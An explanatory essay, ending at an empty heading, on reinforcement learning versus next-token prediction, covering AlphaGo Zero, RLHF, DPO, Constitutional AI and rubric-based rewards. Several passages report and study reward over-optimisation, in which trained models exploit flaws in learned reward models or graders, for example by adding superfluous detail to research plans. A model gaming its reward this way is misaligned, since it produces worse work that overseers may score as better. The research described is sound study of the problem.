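# Will reinforcement learning become a larger part of how AI systems improve?

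## What is the difference between learning to predict text and learning from reward?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, the first and longest stage of building one, developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Later they also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For years, RL was a much smaller part of training than pre-training. Whether it will account for more of AI's future progress depends a good deal on how the two kinds of training work.

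### Predicting the next token

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates prediction with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Training compares these with the word that actually comes next in the text. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word:

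loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.37.

After a batch of such predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At every position, the model gets the true text so far, even if it would have predicted something else. This method, called teacher forcing, means that a model in pre-training never has to continue from its own mistakes.

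### Learning from reward

RL is older than language models, and its vocabulary comes from work on games and control. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, an action is the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. The reward is a number that scores the rollout, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The environment consists of the task, the tools, any simulated surroundings and the scoring rule.

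Training aims at the highest possible average reward over the model's own rollouts. The simplest way to get there is the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into two factors, the direction in which an action becomes more likely and how good the action was:

change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ log p(rollout)

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the direction in which to move the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.

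It is not obvious that this should work, because nobody can take the derivative of a test suite or of a human's opinion. The trick is that nobody has to. Average reward is a sum over all possible rollouts, each one's probability times its reward. A change in the weights alters only the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So:

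∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ p(y) · r(y) ∇ log p(y)

The right-hand side is again an average over the model's rollouts. To estimate it, we sample some rollouts, score them and apply the update above, without needing to know how the scorer works. In the simplest versions, every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier, whether or not it was part of a useful step.

The updates used in learning to predict text and in learning from reward with the policy gradient look very similar, since both raise the log-probability of text. In prediction, somebody else wrote the text, and every example gets full weight. With the policy gradient, the model wrote the text, and each example is weighted by its reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats imitation as a special case of the policy gradient in which the examples come from a fixed dataset and the weight is always 1.

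### One case by hand

Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.2. According to *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the one that actually comes next. The gradient for the right answer is therefore 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the right answer's score gets a push of +0.8 and the wrong answers' scores share a push of −0.8.

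Under RL, the model has to produce the answer itself. When it does, which is one time in five, the reward is 1 and the push is the same +0.8. The other four times, the reward is 0 and so is the push. The average push is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

In practice, developers subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average, so that each attempt's multiplier reflects how much better or worse than usual it was. (Group-based algorithms take the baseline from other attempts at the same problem.) With a baseline of 0.2, a right answer has a multiplier of 0.8 and a wrong one has a multiplier of −0.2. The model then learns from wrong answers too, because making them less likely leaves more probability for the right one.

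| Method | What happens | How often | Push on the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The text supplies the answer | always | +0.80 |
| RL, no baseline | Right attempt | 0.2 | +0.80 |
| RL, no baseline | Wrong attempt | 0.8 | 0 |
| RL, baseline 0.2 | Right attempt | 0.2 | +0.64 |
| RL, baseline 0.2 | Wrong attempt | 0.8 | +0.04 |

Both versions of RL average +0.16. The baseline only makes the individual pushes less erratic.

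With one wrong alternative and a step size of 0.1, one prediction step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to about 0.227, while an average RL step raises it to about 0.205. The prediction gradient is exactly five times the average RL gradient, because 1 divided by 0.2 is five. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that RL on average follows the gradient of p, the chance of success, whereas maximising the likelihood of a correct answer follows the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times as large, or a thousand times as large at p = 0.001.

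### Whose text the model trains on

The pre-training corpus is fixed before training begins, whereas rollouts are generated by the current model and change as it does. At a success rate of 0.2, ten rollouts contain two successes on average. Some updates later they may contain six, and the remaining failures may be of a different kind. Old rollouts also go stale, because the formula averages over what the model would write now. Some lag is tolerable: in one comparison in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got the best results when they let the weights run up to eight updates ahead of the copy generating the rollouts. But developers still have to keep paying for new rollouts for as long as training lasts.

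What a model can learn from imitation depends on what the demonstrators did. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the imitation update as a policy gradient and find that the implied reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 for everything else. A correct proof that is shorter than the one in the dataset therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as gibberish. A model trained by imitation can still write new sentences, because it generalises from many examples, but nothing in its training signal favours a new method for being better. A reward for correct answers can favour such a method, because any method that reaches the correct answer scores 1, even if no person has ever written it down.

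In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) draw on this difference to predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Both are RL researchers making a prediction about their own field. The formulas show only that reward can favour behaviour nobody demonstrated, not that a model will come across it.

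If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is 0 and so is the update. A baseline does not help, since no attempt was better than average. A model with a success rate of 0.001 that makes 16 attempts will fail at all of them about 98% of the time, and the computation spent on those attempts is wasted unless the scorer gives partial credit. Imitation pushes hardest when the model is unlikely to produce the right answer, so a demonstration would give that same model a push of 0.999 on a one-token answer, close to the largest possible.

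Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For a benchmark it is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at larger k. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.2 has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%, while a model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest has 20% on both. Researchers who want to know whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable therefore look at large k as well as at k = 1.

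Pass@k also explains the factor of five. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gradient of log p is an infinite sum of pass@k gradients, each weighted by 1/k. At p = 0.2, the terms are multiples of the pass@1 gradient, and 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. Ordinary RL uses only the first term. The paper proposes including more terms as the number of attempts grows, and reports that this makes extra attempts at test time up to 20 times as efficient as with a standard algorithm on mathematical problems.

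Wu and colleagues blame a 1/p weight for the poor generalisation of imitation, which is compatible with the other paper's finding because p means different things in the two papers. For Wu and colleagues, p is the probability of one particular text, and a large weight on an unlikely text forces the model towards somebody's exact wording. In the other paper, p is the probability of any correct answer, and the extra weight goes to hard problems. Wu and colleagues cancel the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary imitation raised it to 18.0%. They tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest models.

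### The usual order of training

Developers begin with pre-training, which produces a base model. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers to instructions and questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) states that supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training", since the model still predicts the next token and only the text has changed. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts human preferences, or from a check such as a test. All training after pre-training is called post-training.

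Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it needs some successes to reward. A network with random weights would practically never produce a correct proof, so it would learn nothing from a reward for correct proofs. Pre-training raises the success rate on many tasks from practically zero to a level where sampling finds some correct answers, and SFT trains the model to give answers in a format that a scorer can read.

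The boundary between SFT and RL is less firm than the list of stages suggests. In the Self-Taught Reasoner, an early RL method for reasoning, the model attempts problems. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a version that discards the attempts with zero reward and trains the model on the rest with the ordinary prediction loss. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is very nearly the policy gradient without a baseline.

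### Three senses of "a larger part"

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or, more loosely, in hours of use of a GPU, the type of chip that does the calculations. RL compute includes both generating rollouts and learning from them. Khatri and colleagues, for example, used some of their GPUs to generate rollouts and the others to update the weights. Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer. It grows with the length of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so RL can affect inference compute by changing how long that text is.

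RL could become a larger part of AI progress by taking a larger share of training compute, producing a larger share of the gains in ability, or occupying a larger share of developers' effort. One of these shares can grow without the others. Khatri and colleagues put the RL of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also write in their introduction that RL unlocks many of the most important abilities of current models, from reasoning before an answer to acting as an agent. This is a remark rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a few per cent of the compute produced far more than a few per cent of the gains. Conversely, a developer could multiply RL compute on tasks that the model already solves nearly every time and gain almost nothing.

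Effort is not closely tied to either of the other two. Skilled people need a long time to write a good environment, or a scoring rule that a model can't cheat, but this work uses hardly any compute.

RL's share of the gains is the hardest of the three to measure, even in principle. One can test a model before and after RL and credit RL with the difference, but the size of that difference depends on the base model. If pre-training had left the success rate at zero, the same RL run would have added nothing.

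## Why was reinforcement learning thought a minor ingredient, and who argued otherwise?

The best-known case for treating RL as a minor ingredient dates from 2016, before today's language models. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, compared intelligence to a cake in a talk at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* quotes a version in which unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. Earlier that year AlphaGo, a Go program that Google's AI lab DeepMind had trained partly by RL, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, came to think that RL should be most of the cake.

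### LeCun's cherry

LeCun thought RL was a minor ingredient because a reward contains so little feedback. His slides (LeCun, 2017) put the feedback at a few bits for some samples in "pure" RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions in predictive learning. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A game of Go can take hundreds of moves, but the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. A system that predicts the next frame of a video can compare every pixel with what actually appeared. LeCun warned that the bits from prediction were "unreliable bits", presumably because much of the detail in a video is useless.

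The same slides include the remark "Not a jab at RL", next to the news that LeCun's own lab had won a 2016 contest for game-playing programs. The abstract of the 2016 NeurIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, describes predictive models of the world as a necessary component of model-based planning and RL. LeCun was therefore proposing that machines learn how the world works before they learn from reward, as much as he was ranking the two by importance. Reward provides only a few bits of information, which are enough to steer a machine that has already learned how the world works but would otherwise have to teach it everything.

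LeCun (2019) renamed the cake self-supervised learning, in which the machine predicts any part of its input from the parts it has observed. Next-token prediction fits that description, although LeCun's own example was video.

In *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?*, LeCun also objected that the RL behind most game-playing systems needs too many trials to be practical in the real world, whereas people and animals learn a great deal by watching and only occasionally acting.

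The success of GPT-style pre-training pushed RL aside. Silver and Sutton regret the change but explain it fairly. RL had mastered backgammon, Go, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II, always in a simulator with a clear reward, but had not carried over to open-ended problems. Human text contained examples of a huge variety of tasks, and models trained on it were competent at many of them. These models also needed to explore less, because they had already learned from human data roughly what a sensible attempt looks like. RL remained in use mostly as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences.

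None of this settles how large a part RL should play, because LeCun was counting feedback per sample rather than RL's share of compute, gains or effort. A few bits of feedback can help a lot if they are the right ones, and DeepMind tested that in Go.

### What DeepMind took out of AlphaGo

For the original AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with the policy gradient. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations.

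Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and played itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, about 0.4 seconds' worth, favouring moves that the network rated highly or that had turned out well so far. How often the search visited each move gave a new set of move probabilities, usually much better than the network's own. The program played on to the end, the rules determined the winner, and training then adjusted the network to reduce

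loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's forecast of it, π stands for the search's move probabilities and p for the network's. A better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

The second term has the same form as the loss in next-token prediction, except that the target comes from the program's own search instead of from a person. This gave AlphaGo Zero far more feedback than LeCun's estimate for reinforcement learning allowed. In three days it played 4.9 million games, and their results provided at most 4.9 million bits, about as much as LeCun's slide assigns to a few samples of video. But the search also gave the network a full set of target probabilities at every position, and training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion positions in all. The search could supply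 these targets only because a program can simulate Go perfectly.

LeCun's complaint about trials still applies. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

After those three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This famous result is a poor measure of the effect of removing the human games, because DeepMind changed several other things at once. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, mention that the program also dropped some hand-engineered inputs and merged two networks into one. When Silver and colleagues tested network designs separately, on identical data, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging the networks added around 600 more. (A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points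 ahead of the version that beat Lee Sedol. The tests used different conditions, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, but the network design evidently accounts for much of the gap.

Two other comparisons are better evidence about the value of human data. The researchers trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Another program, AlphaGo Master, used the new algorithm and design but kept human data and hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training and 29 million games.

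Master had won 60 out of 60 games against top professionals, so starting from human games clearly had not limited it to human level. In Go, then, imitation alone lost to RL, imitation followed by RL was superhuman, and RL alone was stronger still, by 327 Elo points. Developers of language models use imitation followed by RL, so Master is the closer precedent for their work.

DeepMind then showed that the method worked for games other than Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go, giving it only the rules of each game.

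### "Reward is enough"

The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote the commentary that accompanied the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), he took the result to suggest that RL can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. In 2021 Singh, Silver, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, published a far more general claim under the title "Reward is enough". As Silver and Sutton restate it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

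1. An agent in a complex environment receives a single reward signal.
2. Achieving even a simple goal in such an environment often takes a wide variety of skills.
3. An agent that maximises the reward effectively enough must therefore acquire those skills.
4. So intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, without anyone training each ability separately.

Suppose an agent's only reward is a company's profit. To do very well, it would have to read contracts, forecast demand and negotiate, even though nobody rewarded it for reading. AlphaGo Zero, a small real example, learned from wins and losses alone. It worked out standard corner sequences, the principles of when a group of stones lives or dies, and some openings that were new to professionals. It learned only the skills needed for Go, which is why the second step requires a complex environment.

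The weak point is the phrase "effectively enough" in the third step. The argument is about what maximising reward would produce, and it sets no limit on how many attempts that might take. LeCun's objection is about how many attempts it would take, so both sides could be right. The hypothesis is also very broad. Silver and Sutton note that it may include rewards based on human feedback. If it does, even RLHF counts as an instance, and the slogan hardly separates the two camps.

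Silver and Sutton themselves raise another objection: an agent pursuing one fixed signal seems hard for users to steer towards whatever they want. They propose making the reward adjustable. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and step count into a reward, then corrects the combination over time using the user's reported satisfaction. This is a reasonable answer to the steering objection, although it relies on human judgement again to set the goal and correct the reward, and they admit it does not guarantee perfect alignment. It also does not reduce the number of attempts the agent needs to learn.

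### Do human data set a ceiling?

In 2017 Silver and colleagues wrote only that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system trained to copy it. By 2025 Silver and Sutton were arguing much more firmly that imitating people has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and probably can't. They give several reasons, and the evidence for them differs.

One argument is that useful human data are running out. Silver and Sutton add that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement.

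Another argument for reinforcement learning is that new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. That is true, but an imitator can surpass the people it imitates. Suppose that each of many players finds the best move 60% of the time and that their mistakes are scattered over different moves. A model that learns their combined habits and always picks the most common move will find the best one every time. This fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Silver and Sutton point out that a machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. Averaging would not have corrected that error, and people needed experiments to do it. But this is an argument for new data from the world, and a model could also learn from that data by prediction once somebody had written the results down.

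Their remaining reason is that if an expert scores an agent's proposals by judging whether they are good, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. For example, people who ate the cake should score the recipe. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, and it applies to RL with human raters as much as to imitation.

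Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through RL, using a formal proving system to check them. The human proofs made up about a thousandth of what it learned from. This is good evidence that a system can go beyond its human data when an exact checker is available.

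Silver and Sutton also chart how much of the field's effort and computation goes to RL over time. According to its caption, the chart is a sketch, and it does not separate effort from computation.

### What they have done since

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that three of its new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on DeepMind's StarCraft program. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver likens human data to "a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that runs out. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe a plan with no pre-training at all. Their investment shows that they are confident in the plan, but it isn't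 evidence that the plan works.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*, they want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, and eventually an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. The Indian Express also reports his June 2026 view that generative AI can't make real discoveries because the models only imitate and can't evaluate their own outputs. That may be true of a model trained only to predict, but AlphaProof also started from human proofs, and it had a checker to evaluate its outputs.

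The Indian Express lists LeCun with Sutton among the researchers who call language models a dead end, even though the models' pre-training looks much like the unsupervised learning that made up most of LeCun's cake. The two men agree more than LeCun's description of RL as the cherry suggests. In the abstract for his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton calls for world models and planning, much as LeCun did in 2016. Neither they nor Silver advocate the large developers' approach of pre-training followed by RL. If RL becomes a larger part of that approach, it won't vindicate Silver's plan to do without pre-training.

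### How much of Go carries over to language?

Go has exact rules, a clear winner and games that computers can play very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 a second. One side wins even when both play at random, so an untrained program's first game produces a reward. Because the program plays itself, its opponent is always about as good as it is.

A language model with random weights has nothing comparable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and nearly equal probabilities, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^45 attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take more than a billion billion times the age of the universe, and accepting a million different wordings would not make it feasible. A particular one-token answer is feasible, at about one success in 32,000 attempts, but training on one-token answers is a poor way to teach a model to write a proof.

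| Task | Exact rules? | Cheap to attempt? | Clear result? | Reward from random attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every game |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Practically never |
| Maths problem with a known answer | For the answer, not the reasoning | Yes | Yes | Only if the answer is very short |
| Program with tests | Yes | Usually | As good as the tests | Practically never |
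| Fitness advice | No | No, results take months | Partly | Practically never |
| Essay | No | Cheap to write, costly to judge | No | Practically never |

Once pre-training has produced a model that sometimes succeeds, formal proofs, mathematics and programming share most of the features that made Go easy for reinforcement learning. Developers concentrated on mathematics and code when they trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. On these tasks, LeCun's view that prediction should come first and reward afterwards is compatible with Silver's confidence in reward.

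LeCun's objection about trials applies fully to fitness advice, one of Silver and Sutton's examples. An agent that checks each user's resting heart rate every three months gets four results per user a year, so it would need about 1.2 million users to collect as many results in a year as AlphaGo Zero had in three days. Silver and Sutton concede that learning from physical experience can't go faster than the events themselves. Simulation might help, but Sutton's own "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarises it, is that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

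No rule determines whether an essay is good, and there is often no later result to measure. More computing power would not provide such a result, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion of the essay or from a reward model.

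## How are human and AI judgements turned into a reward?

People can say which of two essays is better, but they can't read every attempt an RL run produces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than they could pay people to watch. They asked people to judge a small sample of the agents' behaviour, trained a second network to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the second network is called the reward model.

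### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because, in some tasks, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

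The Bradley-Terry formula connects the choices to scores. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters, as in Elo ratings. The reward model learns to predict the person's choice with the same logarithmic loss as in pre-training. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

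*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gave 36 comparisons from a single prompt. In one test, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors they had learned from, which is close to the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other (about 73%).

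### Training against the score

The last step is RL on the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training maximises the average, over prompts x and the model's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30 points of reward.

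The reward model learned from answers that the starting model tends to write, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty keeps the policy near the text where the scores mean something. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best possible policy under this objective is

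π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, a penalty weight of β = 1 makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and with no penalty the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability. With a penalty, the starting model still matters, because each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score.

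In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size (175 billion), they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Fine-tuning had made the model much more useful without making it larger. Only part of this gain came from RL, since the contractors already preferred models with supervised fine-tuning alone to GPT-3, and RL then added to the lead. The contractors were judging how well the answers served a customer's request, so their preference doesn't show that the small model knew more. On some public benchmarks, RLHF made the models worse than GPT-3. Mixing pre-training updates into the RL training greatly reduced these losses but did not remove them all.

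### Dropping the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without training a reward model or running RL. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of that policy, so that r(x, y) equals β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can then write the probability of a person's choice using only the policy and the starting model, and train the policy directly to make the recorded choices likely. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO takes much less computation because the model doesn't have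 to generate new answers during training, but this also means that nobody judges what the changed model would write. Rafailov and colleagues call the method free of RL, so a developer who replaces RLHF with DPO makes RL a smaller part of training.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of these answers are good, and others score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises.

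It would take a great many human labels to measure this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the people. They treated its scores as the true quality and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. On these they trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against those. The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell, following

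true score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True score (start = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

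Whatever the constants, a curve of this form returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Without a drift penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far out, training for 2.7 times as many steps as it takes to reach the peak would undo the whole improvement. For years developers ran RLHF only briefly, probably because training past the peak would have meant paying for compute that made the model worse.

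Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model but didn't improve the true score at any given distance from it. The effect was like stopping early, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did raise the peak true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that DPO-type methods have the same problem and that the same formula fits them well, using GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality.

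Christiano and colleagues had already found another remedy, which was to keep collecting comparisons during training. People then see how the agent has begun to exploit the reward and rate that behaviour lower. But people have to keep up with the training run, and a model could do that more easily.

### Feedback from another model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote around ten principles in plain English. A model first answered harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised each answer using a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and another model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers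 trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for RL as in RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to earlier models that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

This makes labels cheap, but the reward is still a learned estimate, and the model being trained can still learn to exploit it. A single score for overall quality also doesn't show which qualities it rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed giving each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, a rubric, and having a model decide which of them an answer meets. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for explaining possible causes. An answer that advises emergency care and explains possible causes, but doesn't ask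 about other symptoms, gets 0.7. A rubric can also give points for avoiding specific faults. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have applied the method to creative writing, healthcare, scientific assistance and long research reports.

Another way to improve the judge is to let it reason before it scores. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a reward model that first writes the principles relevant to a question, then a critique of the answer, and then a score. The model does this several times and combines the scores by voting. The review also covers the *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which compares two answers on several criteria before choosing one. It learns by RL, with a reward for agreeing with human judgements, and this agreement can be checked even for tasks that have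 no checkable answer, such as writing an essay.

Judging takes compute, since the judge has to read, and perhaps reason about, every rollout. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) proposes a judge that writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain. If judged rewards become more common, part of any growth in RL compute will be used for grading.

### Research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that judged rewards can work where no program can check the answer, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They wanted a model to write better research plans, which nobody can test without doing the research. A model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten things a good plan must contain from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, wrote plans for the goals without seeing the rubrics, and a frozen copy of the same model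 graded the plans using the rubrics. Grading a plan with a rubric is easier than writing one without it, so a model can usefully grade a copy of itself that is still being trained.

The researchers then hired 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 45 minutes on each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and when all three agreed, they chose it for 31 goals and the earlier plan for 2. Their overall ratings rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but they rated the new plans as less feasible and somewhat less clear about how to carry them out. Nobody ran the experiments, so the study doesn't show whether the new plans would produce better results.

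Imitation did much worse than RL on this task. In a test with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's plans initially met 12.0% of rubric items. Supervised fine-tuning on summaries of the papers' own solutions lowered this to 3.4%, because the model copied their style and began to ignore the stated requirements. RL, with the small model grading itself, raised it to 21.7%. With a larger grader, removing the drift penalty raised the score from 23.3% to 29.7%, which makes sense if the penalty mostly limits how much the model changes during training.

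Over-optimisation appeared here too. The model's grades for itself rose throughout training, but from about step 120 they began to diverge from Claude's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have been rewarding. The researchers used the version from step 100.

### Medical and scientific answers

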